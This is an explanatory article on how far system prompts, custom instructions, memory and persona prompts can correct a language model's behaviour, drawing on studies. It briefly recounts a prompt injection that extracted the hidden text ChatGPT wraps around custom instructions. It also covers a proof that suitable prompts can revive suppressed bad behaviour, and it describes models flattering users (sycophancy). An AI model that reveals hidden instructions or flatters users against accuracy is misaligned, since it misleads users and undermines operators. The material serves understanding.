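# How far system prompts and personalisation can correct a language model's behaviour

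## What are system prompts, custom instructions and memory?

A system prompt is text placed before a conversation with an AI language model to set the model's behaviour. The company that runs the product usually writes it. Custom instructions are standing requests that a user writes once and the product adds to each conversation. Memory is information from earlier conversations that the product stores and gives to the model again in later ones. All three reach the model as ordinary text. Companies and users rely on them to correct a model's errors and habits because text takes minutes to change, while retraining a model takes data, engineers and a lot of computing power. Users of a commercial chatbot cannot retrain its model themselves.

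### From predicting words to following instructions

The models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one (usually a likely one), adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. After "The capital of France is", nearly all of the probability falls on "Paris". After "My favourite city is", it spreads over many names. Two things determine those probabilities:

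P(next token | context, weights)

A model's weights are the numbers, typically billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model processes before it produces its next word. It includes instructions, information about the user, and the conversation so far, with the model's own replies. Correcting a mistake in one conversation doesn't change the weights, so the correction has no effect on a new conversation unless the product carries some text over.

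A language model is first trained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. This makes it good at continuing documents, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, since many documents contain lists of questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or preferences, changes this. OpenAI (2025) explains in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, that it fine-tuned them on conversations laid out as lists of messages, in which the model plays only the assistant.

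In preference fine-tuning, people or another model judge which of two replies to the same request is better, and training then makes replies like the better one more probable. This suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to describe, such as tact. It also passes on the judges' weaknesses, so if they favour flattery, the model will learn to flatter.

A system prompt works only because of earlier training. The words "answer in French" affect the next token because fine-tuning has made the model likely to follow such instructions. A prompt-level correction, meaning an attempt to change behaviour by adding text to the context, therefore relies on dispositions already in the weights.

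### The layers of text in a deployed assistant

By the time a user's question reaches the model, the product has usually put a good deal of other text around it.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who can see it | When the model gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that runs the product | Often only the company | From the start of every conversation |
| Developer instructions | The maker of an app built on someone else's model | The developer, usually not the app's users | With the app's requests |
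| Custom instructions | The user | The user | In every conversation while switched on |
| Personality preset | The company writes it, the user picks it | The user sees a name and a description | In every conversation once chosen |
| Memory | The product, from past chats, with edits by the user | The user, sometimes only as a summary | When it bears on the request, or from the start, depending on the product |
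| Conversation | The user and the model | The user | As it grows |

A user profile is a short description of the user placed in the context. The user may write it as part of the custom instructions, or the product may generate it from past conversations and keep it in memory.

Companies vary widely in how much they reveal about their system prompts. Claude's system prompt supplies current facts, such as which models Anthropic sells, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic's *System prompts* publishes one version for each current model, which some chats use when web search is off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used when web search is on. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that users may not know that system or developer messages exist. Developers may also be unaware of a system message that OpenAI has inserted above their own.

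When the layers conflict, the model needs an order of precedence. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI put its own fixed rules first, then system messages, developer messages, user messages, and finally weak defaults called guidelines. Web pages and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. A later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If a shop builds a support bot and tells it to discuss only orders, the bot should politely refuse a customer's request for a poem.

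OpenAI trains its models towards this order, but concedes that its released models do not yet fully match the document. The company also keeps revising the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects company announcements, lists a revision on October 29, 2026 that added guidance on memory and personalisation and retired most of the detailed guidance on style.

The context also has a maximum length. When a conversation exceeds it, ChatGPT shortens the history, prioritising the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain in the context.

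### Custom instructions and presets since 2023

OpenAI launched custom instructions on July 20, 2023, first as a trial for paying subscribers. The feature responded to complaints that every conversation started from scratch. OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* (2023) gives the examples of a teacher who no longer has to repeat that the class is third-grade science, and a shopper whose grocery list should always serve six. The company warned that the model might overlook instructions or apply them where the user did not intend.

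ChatGPT's custom instructions form had two boxes, one for what ChatGPT should know about the user and one for how it should respond, according to Boston College's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. The college said the second box had a much greater effect, though this was a practitioner's impression and not a measurement.

On launch day someone got the model to disclose the text that OpenAI wrapped around the first box. The method was prompt injection, which means writing a message that makes a model depart from its instructions, here by revealing them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented*, published the opening of it. With that text, the context of OpenAI's imagined teacher can be roughly reconstructed. Suppose the teacher has also asked for short answers, and now wants to get red wine out of a carpet. The model would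 have had before it:

1. OpenAI's own system prompt.
2. The wrapper. In it OpenAI explained that the user had supplied the information that follows, that the profile appears in all of this user's conversations, and that it is therefore "not relevant to 99% of requests". The model was to "quietly think about" how closely the request related to the profile before answering.
3. The profile: teaches third-grade science.
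4. The request for short answers.
5. The question about the carpet.

Most of the wrapper's opening is meant to stop the model from using the profile. Everything in the context can affect the next token, so a line about third-grade science can push a cleaning tip towards a lesson on pigments for eight-year-olds. The wrapper did not entirely prevent this. The Boston College page gives an example in which its writer had listed lifelong learning as an interest, and ChatGPT then told them what a "life-long learner" would appreciate.

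The feature has since grown. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the current limits as 1,500 characters on the free and cheapest plans and 5,000 on the others. In 2025 OpenAI added personality presets, ready-made styles that a user picks from a menu. On November 12 of that year it revised them, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025): "Listener" became Friendly, "Robot" became Efficient, and Professional, Candid and Quirky joined the list. From that day, changes to these settings also took effect in conversations already under way, where before they had reached only new ones. (The help page on custom instructions still states both rules, a few paragraphs apart.)

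OpenAI later added finer controls. Its *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes settings of more, default or less for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. The intended scope of the presets and these controls is narrow. OpenAI says that a preset guides how ChatGPT communicates without changing its abilities or safety rules, and that a user with the Friendly preset who asks for code should still get plain code.

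Other companies divide the layers differently. Claude has account-wide instructions, separate instructions for each project, and "styles" that control format and delivery, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. An employer can add its own instructions, which Anthropic includes in every message anyone in the organisation sends.

### Memory

Users write custom instructions deliberately, while memory mostly accumulates automatically. On April 10, 2025, ChatGPT became able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Anthropic extended memory to all Claude users in March 2026, according to Glennon's guide for Syracuse University, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*.

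ChatGPT can now draw on much more than past chats. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT searches this material only when it seems likely to help. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may leave things out, and the list of sources under a reply may not show everything that shaped it. Claude's memory is easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes how Claude saves separate topics during a conversation, each of which the user can open, edit or delete. By default, Claude's memory leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion.

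In both products, deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete what was saved to memory from it, so a false or outdated detail can remain. If the teacher moves to fifth grade and mentions it in passing, memory may contain the new grade while the custom instructions still contain the old one, and the model receives both.

### Changing the model instead of the text

A weight-level correction changes a model's behaviour by training it further or editing its weights directly. The change then applies in every conversation that uses the altered model, without adding anything to the context. This requires examples, computing power and testing. Because the model uses the same weights for every topic, training aimed at one habit can disturb others.

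Activation steering alters a model's internal signals, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes its context. The text and the weights stay the same. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of text, such as flattering and blunt replies, and take the average difference between the signals as a direction, *v*. While the model runs, they add a multiple of *v* to the signal *h*, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. The number *α* sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the signal the other way. This requires access to the model's internals, which ordinary ChatGPT and Claude users do not have.

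### Five tests of a correction

Suppose a user is tired of a model that agrees with everything and writes, "Tell me when I am wrong." Asking whether this instruction has corrected the model raises several separate questions.

Text in a system prompt, custom instructions or memory has the clear advantage of affecting the very next reply. This helps companies as well as users, though a careless edit spreads just as fast. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on January 22, 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by updating a system prompt, with no new model.

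One test of a custom instruction is whether it carries over to new topics. If a user wrote one after a bad answer about taxes, it should help just as much when the same user is wrong about a drug dose.

A model may follow an instruction less closely as a conversation grows longer, a decline called instruction drift. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.1 includes a small example. Told to always answer in six words, the older GPT-5 acknowledged the rule in six words, but when asked where to travel, it wrote a six-word sentence followed by several more. GPT-5.1 kept to six words. OpenAI chose this two-question demonstration to promote the newer model, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.1, but it shows how quickly GPT-5 could break a simple rule.

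A model told to find fault may, as a side effect, start objecting to true claims. A user who only counts objections would see that as a success.

Someone has to maintain an instruction by noticing when it stops working, rewording it, and removing it when it no longer fits. The underlying model also changes. OpenAI added GPT-5.1 to ChatGPT in November 2025 and had removed it by March 11, 2026, when it moved existing conversations to successor models. Anyone who had tuned their wording to GPT-5.1 could use it with that model for only four months.

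The way to judge whether a correction has worked depends on whether the user is complaining about an error or a preference. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, a reference book can settle the matter, whatever the user would like to hear. But only the user can judge whether the model has met a preference, such as for shorter answers or no em dashes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that tone and style may shift with hints from the context, while truthfulness and objectivity should give way only to an explicit instruction.

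Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when the model should correct or disagree with them, makes it hard in practice to separate taste from accuracy. A user can like a warm tone, which is a matter of taste, but can also like being told that a faulty calculation is right, and would probably rate that reply highly. User satisfaction is therefore a fair measure of a change in style but a poor measure of a change in accuracy.

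## How does an instruction change what a model writes?

An instruction changes the probability of each token in a reply. Take the teacher with the stained carpet, who asked for short answers (the instructions, *s*), mentioned teaching third-grade science (the user information, *u*), and now wants to know how to remove red wine (the question, *x*). The probability that the model writes a particular reply *y* is

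p(y | s, u, x) = p(y₁ | s, u, x) × p(y₂ | s, u, x, y₁) × p(y₃ | s, u, x, y₁, y₂) × …

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. The instruction appears in every factor. So do the tokens that the model has already written, which gives the instruction an indirect effect as well. If the request for short answers makes a brisk opening such as "Blot it" more likely, that opening makes a brisk continuation more likely in turn.

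The formula leaves the weights implicit. With θ for the weights, the two kinds of correction look like this:

- A new instruction turns p_θ(y | s, u, x) into p_θ(y | s′, u, x).
- Further training turns p_θ(y | s, u, x) into p_θ′(y | s, u, x).

Rewording the instruction *s* changes the model's output probabilities, but only within the range its current weights can produce. Training changes that range by changing the weights.

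### How attention carries an instruction to each new word

Most current language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers move information between tokens. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers (vectors), called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far. Better matches get larger shares of attention, and the shares add up to one. The layer's output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares.

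Suppose, to keep things simple, that the instruction is a single token with value *v*. Let *a* be the share of attention it receives, and *t* the output that the layer would have produced without it. The output with the instruction is

t′ = (1 − a) t + a v

Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If t = (1, 1), v = (1, 5) and the instruction receives half of the attention, the output moves to (1, 3). A small feedforward network then processes this output, and the whole process repeats through dozens of layers. The last layer's output determines the probabilities for the next token. When the model computes the token after that, it can still use the instruction's keys and values.

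The shares add up to one, so a larger share for other text leaves less for the instruction. If the instruction's share falls to a tenth, the output in the example is only (1, 1.4). *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes how the share of a prefix (trained vectors placed ahead of the input) tends to be small when the input is long relative to the prefix. Such dilution is one plausible reason why instructions can weaken over many turns, but training can prevent it by producing queries and keys that keep an instruction's share high.

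Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) point out in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* that a transformer processes the system prompt, the user's text and its own reply as one sequence. It applies the same arithmetic to a system prompt as to a question, so the order of precedence that OpenAI wants between system and user messages has to come from training.

### Context as a temporary weight change

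Prompting can also be described as a change to the model's weights, which makes it resemble training. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a transformer block given extra context produces the same output as it would without that context but with different weights.

The paper's simplified block is an attention layer followed by a feedforward network, which first multiplies the attention output by a weight matrix, W. The block omits the shortcut connections of real transformers. A(x) is the attention output without the instruction, and A(C, x) is the output with it, where *x* is the one token that the block is processing, not the whole question. The instruction contributes the difference, ΔA = A(C, x) − A(x).

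The goal is a weight change, ΔW, that gives the same result without the instruction:

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(C, x)

Subtracting W A(x) from both sides leaves

ΔW A(x) = W ΔA

Many matrices satisfy this equation. As long as A(x) is not zero, the smallest of them, measured by the sum of the squares of its entries, is

ΔW = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying both sides by A(x) confirms this. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the denominator cancels and W ΔA remains. The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. It can therefore change W along only one direction.

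In the earlier example, A(x) = (1, 1) and A(C, x) = (1, 3), so ΔA = (0, 2). Let W have the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1).

1. W ΔA = (0, 2).
2. ‖A(x)‖² = 1² + 1² = 2.
3. ΔW is the column (0, 2) times the row (1, 1), divided by 2. Its rows are (0, 0) and (1, 1).
4. W + ΔW has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). Multiplied by A(x) = (1, 1), it gives (2, 3).
5. The original W, multiplied by A(C, x) = (1, 3), also gives (2, 3).

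If we delete the instruction, ΔA becomes (0, 0) and every entry of ΔW becomes zero. The instruction made the model produce the output that an altered W would have produced, but W itself never changed. Fine-tuning does change W, and the changes are saved.

The weight change also differs from token to token. Suppose the attention output for the next token is (1, −1) without the instruction, and that half the attention again goes to the instruction, giving (1, 2). The matching ΔW now has the rows (0, 0) and (1.5, −1.5). The matrix from the previous token would have no effect here, since (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. So an instruction corresponds to a series of small weight changes, and in general no single fixed change reproduces them all exactly.

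A fixed change to the weights can come close to reproducing a context's effect, though. Dherin and colleagues fitted one matrix to the effects of a context on up to 100 tokens at once, using a one-layer model. As they included more tokens, the matrix also became a good substitute for the context on tokens left out of the fit. If this worked at scale, a company could replace a long system prompt with a small weight change and save the cost of processing the text.

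The researchers tested the equivalence on models that predicted numbers from other numbers, a task called linear regression. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with context and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. The researchers also trained the model on the examples from its context, and the resulting weight changes pointed in similar directions to the implicit ones. But the theorem holds for any context and any weights, even random ones, so it can't show that a model has learned anything useful from its instructions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to more realistic transformer blocks, where the weight change still has rank one, and leaves models trained on language for future work.

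### What a prompt does inside a language model

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how an instruction changes a language model's internal signals at each token. They had a model write a reply under an instruction, ran the same reply through the model without the instruction, and subtracted one set of signals from the other.

When the researchers prompted Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to be sycophantic, the signals changed a lot at some tokens and barely at others. Ordinary activation steering adds its vector at the same strength at every token. The researchers built a version that uses a small formula to calculate the strength for each token from the current signal, and they trained it to copy the prompt's effect.

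Heyman and Vandeputte compared steering with prompting on three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), using another model to score how strongly the replies showed each trait. They compared the methods at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. On Llama-3.2-3B, steering one layer scored 57.4 at constant strength and 66.8 at varying strength, while prompting scored 91.5. Steering every layer scored higher than prompting, with 92.5 at varying strength and 95.8 at constant strength. The constant version's success counts against the idea that the strength must vary. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers move the effect of constant steering to the places where it is needed.

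Format instructions were harder to copy with steering. The larger Gemma 2 model followed 85.7% of them when they were in the prompt, and at most 71.9% when steering replaced them. Part of the gap came from instructions that included a number, such as a request for three sections, which a single vector cannot specify. Without those, steering beat prompting on three of the four models. But for several kinds of format instruction, the copy hardly improved with training, which suggests that their effect does not lie along one direction. The effect of "Be flattering" may be close to adding one vector at the right moments, but a layout rule needs something more complicated. All the models had between two and nine billion parameters, so larger ones may work differently.

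### Can a prompt teach a model something new?

Petrov and colleagues proved a limit on what any text placed before the input can do within an attention layer. They studied prefix-tuning, in which researchers place trained vectors before the input at every layer. A prefix can reproduce the effect of any text prompt, so any limit on prefixes also applies to text prompts.

The limit follows from the averaging described above. Suppose that, while the model processes the word "it", one attention layer gives "carpet" 60% of the attention and "wine" 40%. An instruction that takes half the attention leaves them with 30% and 20%. The ratio is still three to two, and no prefix can change it in that layer. The prefix can only add its own values to the average. Fine-tuning can change the queries and keys, so it can make "wine" the stronger match.

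To see whether this matters, the researchers trained tiny transformers on lists of digits, then tried to obtain other behaviour with a prefix alone.

| What the model had learned | What the prefix was for | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% |
| Sorting upwards, sorting downwards, adding one, adding two | Any one of these four | 90% to 98% |
| The same four tasks | Sorting upwards, then adding one | 93% |
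| The same four tasks | Replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning taught the model that sorted in ascending order to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. The prefixes selected and combined skills the model already had, but did not teach it a new one.

The proof covers one layer at a time. But a prefix changes one layer's output, which is the next layer's input, so it can change the next layer's attention pattern. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* reports that prefixes considerably altered the attention patterns of large language models and still performed badly. If so, fixed attention ratios are not the main reason for the poor results.

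*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) showed that a single attention head (one unit of an attention layer) can approximate any continuous function on a hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one. Only the prefix has to change from one function to the next. Petrov had originally set out to prove that prompting has a fundamental limit.

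The construction works like a lookup table. Each prefix vector encodes a location on the sphere and the answer for that location. An input gives most of its attention to the nearest locations and receives a blend of their answers. More locations give a closer approximation. The earlier limit still holds, because the ratios of attention within the input never change, and the approximation comes entirely from the attention that the input gives to the prefix.

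The prefix may need to be very long. For vectors of nine numbers, the length that the theorem guarantees to be enough grows as (1/ε)³⁷⁸, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error multiplies this length by a number with 114 digits. This is an upper bound, so a much shorter prefix might be enough. The researchers also chose the head's weights by hand to make the construction work.

The other universality results have a similar limitation. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that a single transformer can perform any computation a computer can, given the right prompt, but that transformer is also specially designed. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that even an attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions, given the right vectors as a prompt. If even a network that has learned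 nothing about wine stains can be universal, then universality is poor evidence that a prompt can make good use of what a trained model has learned.

Users also have to write in words, which are far more restrictive than freely chosen vectors. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 27 ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question, and a one-token instruction can select at most three of them. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, proved that text prompts of manageable length cannot make a fixed transformer solve every task. They also found that very short prompts seldom fix a model's failures on long tasks, and that very long ones can outweigh the question so much that different questions get the same answer. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. These results concern worst cases and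 artificial tasks, and a user who wants shorter answers may well find a good wording on the first try.

A model's training can also prevent a prompt from producing the desired behaviour. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers a model that has learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias. Suppose the next coin comes up heads either 20% or 80% of the time. An ideal predictor would start by giving those two biases equal probability. Example flips in the context can't produce this starting point, because any sequence of flips makes one bias most likely and other biases less likely the further they are from it. Prompts made of trained vectors improved the predictions but did not overcome this limit, while changing the weights let the model adapt more.

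According to *Universal In-context Approximation* (Petrov, 2025), it is still an open question whether models trained on internet text have the universal property. This may not matter much for most of the corrections that users ask for. A current chatbot can already write briefly, avoid a phrase or tell someone that they are wrong, so the instruction only has to make that behaviour more likely than the model's trained habits.

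### Why an unwanted habit comes back

Suppressing a habit is a different problem from adding a skill. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved part:

p = w p_bad + (1 − w) p_good

Here *w* is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Text in the context changes the balance according to how well it fits each part:

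new odds of bad to good = old odds × p_bad(text) / p_good(text)

An instruction that fits the good part much better than the bad one makes the odds of the bad part very small. They never reach zero, because multiplying positive numbers never gives zero, so later text can raise them again. Assuming the two parts are distinct enough, Wolf and colleagues used this to prove that, for any behaviour training has made rare but not removed, some prompt can bring it back. A protective system prompt increases the amount of text needed, roughly in proportion to its own length, but cannot rule the behaviour out. In their test on Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, the default protective prompt delayed the bad behaviour by about one sentence.

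The mixture is a simplification. No one can separate a real model into a good half and a bad half, so the researchers used separately trained models as stand-ins. The theorem also concerns people who are trying to defeat the instruction. Ordinary users face a milder version of the problem, in which the habit returns by chance.

Suppose that a model uses the pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" in 30% of its sentences, and that a user forbids it. The odds of the pattern are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Let the instruction cut them a hundredfold, to 0.0043, which is a probability of 0.43% per sentence. If each sentence is an independent draw, the chance that a reply of 20 sentences contains the pattern at least once is

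1 − (1 − 0.0043)²⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. The result depends heavily on the size of the cut:

| Cut in the odds | Sentences with the pattern | 20-sentence replies with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 99.9% |
| Tenfold | 4.1% | 57% |
| Hundredfold | 0.43% | 8% |
| Thousandfold | 0.04% | 0.9% |

With the hundredfold cut, the pattern goes from an average of six uses per reply to fewer than one use in every ten replies. By any normal standard, the instruction has worked very well. But someone who reads ten of these replies still has a 57% chance of seeing the pattern at least once, and may reasonably conclude that the model did not follow the instruction.

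Sentences in a real reply are not independent, because once the pattern appears, it becomes part of the context and can make another use more likely. For the same overall rate, the lapses would then fall in fewer replies, with more in each. A fine-tuned model whose odds of using the pattern had fallen a hundredfold would lapse as often as a prompted model with the same reduction, so training has an advantage here only if it reduces the odds further.

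## Can instructions make a model more accurate?

An instruction to avoid a phrase asks for something the model can already do. An instruction to be accurate may ask for something it can't do, because the right answer may not be in its weights at all. Suppose a user wants to know when a local museum closes on Fridays, and adds one of these lines to the context:

- "The museum closes at nine on Fridays" gives the model a fact.
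- "Think carefully and get your facts right" asks it to recall better.
- "If you don't know, say so" asks it to admit ignorance.
- "You are an expert on the city's museums" asks it to act as an expert.

Only the line that states the museum's closing time gives the model information about it. The other lines would read the same if the museum closed at five, so they can only change how the model uses the information it already has. Asking the model to be careful might make it more likely to give the right time if training left a weak trace of that time in its weights. Without that trace, the best possible reply those other lines can produce is "I don't know".

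### Giving the model a fact

Companies routinely supply facts through the context. A model's training data ends some months before its release, so its weights contain little about events just before that cutoff and nothing about later ones. Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude in 2025 included the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election. They also listed Anthropic's models. Without that list, Claude might well describe an older model as the newest one, however firmly the user asked for accuracy.

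A model can often use a fact in its context more flexibly than one it learned by fine-tuning. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) tested this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model family, with statements that linked a name to a description. Models of four sizes scored between 96.67% and 100% when asked to reverse a statement in their context. When the smallest model was instead fine-tuned on statements that put the description first, it could supply the name from the description 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0% when asked for the description from the name. A model fine-tuned on "The museum's curator is Ada Brandt" could thus name the curator but could not say who Ada Brandt is.

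GPT-3 is an old model, but later work supports the comparison more generally. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen et al., 2025) compared facts given in context with facts learned by fine-tuning, and found that models often generalised better from facts in context. So if users will ask about a fact in several ways, putting it in the system prompt is often better than fine-tuning the model on it, as long as there is room.

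### When the fact contradicts what the model learned

Suppose a model learned during training that a museum closes at five, but the context gives a later time. The model should use the later time if the museum has since extended its hours, but not if the user misread a poster. The context is the same in both cases, so the model has to weigh it against what it learned.

*When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) measured how well models revise their answers when an expert disagrees. In a July 2026 run, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered 91.8% of 244 questions correctly. It then received an expert's contrary view on each question and could revise its answer. It corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers but gave up 27.7% of its right ones.

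Those rates suggest that the model could somewhat tell good corrections from bad ones, but its accuracy still fell by 19.7 points because it had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. The percentages work out to about 14 of 20 wrong answers corrected and 62 of 224 right answers lost. At these rates, the expert would have helped only a model that started with less than about 72% accuracy, though the 70% is a rough figure because there were only 20 wrong answers to correct. A user who copies the closing time from the museum's website will usually be right, unlike an expert who contradicts a model that is right 92% of the time. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the design of the test, and the two rates are the more useful result.

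Newer models differ a lot in how readily they change their answers. On 250 questions where the expert gave an answer without reasons, GPT-5.6-terra lost 8.8 points of accuracy when the expert disagreed, and Grok-4.5 lost 4.8. Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever changed its answer. That is sensible when someone offers no reasons, but it would be unhelpful to a user who was telling the model about new opening hours.

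### Telling the model that it is an expert

Prompting guides were already recommending "Act as a…" in mid-2023. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested this advice using 162 personas, from lawyer to mother, and 2,410 factual multiple-choice questions. The 2024 revision covers nine open models from four families. None of the personas significantly improved accuracy compared with using no persona, and some reduced it. Personas matched to the question's field, such as a lawyer for a law question, scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than the others.

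Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers picked the best persona for each question after seeing the results. But when they had to predict the best persona, most of their methods did little better than picking at random, and on a Qwen model they did worse. Much of the gain from picking afterwards may have been luck. If each persona just made the model guess again among four options, at least one of ten personas would be right on 94% of the questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰), with no way to predict which one.

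More recent tests on factual questions show mixed results, with several clear losses. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found that accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small Mistral model without a persona correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. The same personas improved format and tone, and a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more attacks. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona strengthens the behaviour taught by fine-tuning but interferes with recalling facts from earlier training.

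Giving a model a medical role can be an especially unreliable way to improve its accuracy. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), telling Phi-3 Mini to answer as a practising physician cut its score on medical exam questions from 48.0% to 26.5%. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) found that medical personas raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and lowered it by a similar amount in primary care. A hospital that tested such a prompt only in its emergency department could therefore miss a loss of accuracy in its clinics.

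Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, give a more favourable picture. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, and expert personas helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the persona. But irrelevant details could do real damage. The researchers also told the models things like "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green", and the worst of these lines cost almost 30 points on some tasks. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the largest ones, with 70 billion parameters or more. (Details about the user can lower accuracy too.)

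For open-ended questions, giving a model an expert role mostly changes how its answers read. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions with and without expert roles, and a Claude model scored the answers out of five. With the most carefully chosen roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers with roles were also longer and had more caveats and technical terms. Users could easily mistake this for better knowledge, so the role is risky for anyone who can't check the content.

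The best case for expert roles comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models with a role and a request to think step by step, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest gains came on algebra problems with five options, where Gemma 3 12B scored 23% with the step-by-step request alone and 67% with a role added. But 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the same model solved over 85% of the school maths problems in another benchmark, with or without a role. The scoring software also took the first capital letter from A to E that it found as the answer, so the role may have mainly changed how the model laid out its answer, and only partly how well it did algebra.

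The results for OpenAI's models are similar. On the school maths problems, asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step barely changed its score, from 86.8% with the bare question to 87.0%. Adding a role to that request lowered the score to 85.8%. On algebra, GPT-4.1 scored 80.3% with the bare question, 82.7% with the best role from a fixed list, and only 68.5% with a role it had chosen itself. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

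### Short answers and invented facts

Language models sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or have no basis, which researchers call hallucination. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Giskard, found that asking for short answers can increase hallucination, even though a short answer leaves less room for invention. Some of the benchmark's questions rest on a false premise, such as one that asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party wins the election. A sample wrong answer names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the two governments.

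Le Jeune and colleagues compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Asking for brevity made 11 of 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a brief answer leaves no room for the explanation a model needs to reject a false claim. A model asked about a plan that doesn't exist can answer "Italy" in one word, but it needs a sentence or two to explain that there is no such plan.

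These models dated from early 2025 or before. A later round, *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025), included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that the newest flagship models were not significantly more factual than their predecessors from 18 months earlier. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were better at rejecting a false claim that the user stated openly, but had no advantage when the claim was assumed in a question, as in the example about France.

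There is also evidence that brevity improves accuracy. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports that a word limit raised the accuracy of large models by 26 points. But Hakim tested this on only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had beaten large ones on them. When a model has failed a set of problems, almost any change of wording gives it another chance to get them right, so part of the gain probably comes from the selection. Some of the gain may still be real, because a self-contained maths problem has no false premise to refute and a long answer gives the model more opportunities to go wrong.

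Brevity also distorts the measurement of errors. If each claim a model makes has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, a reply with ten claims contains at least one error 65% of the time, and a reply with three claims only 27% of the time. The shorter reply looks more reliable, although the model's accuracy per claim is the same. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) found this effect in answers based on supplied documents. One-sentence answers scored higher than detailed ones for faithfulness to the documents, but detailed answers scored higher once length was controlled for. The study used only 50 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

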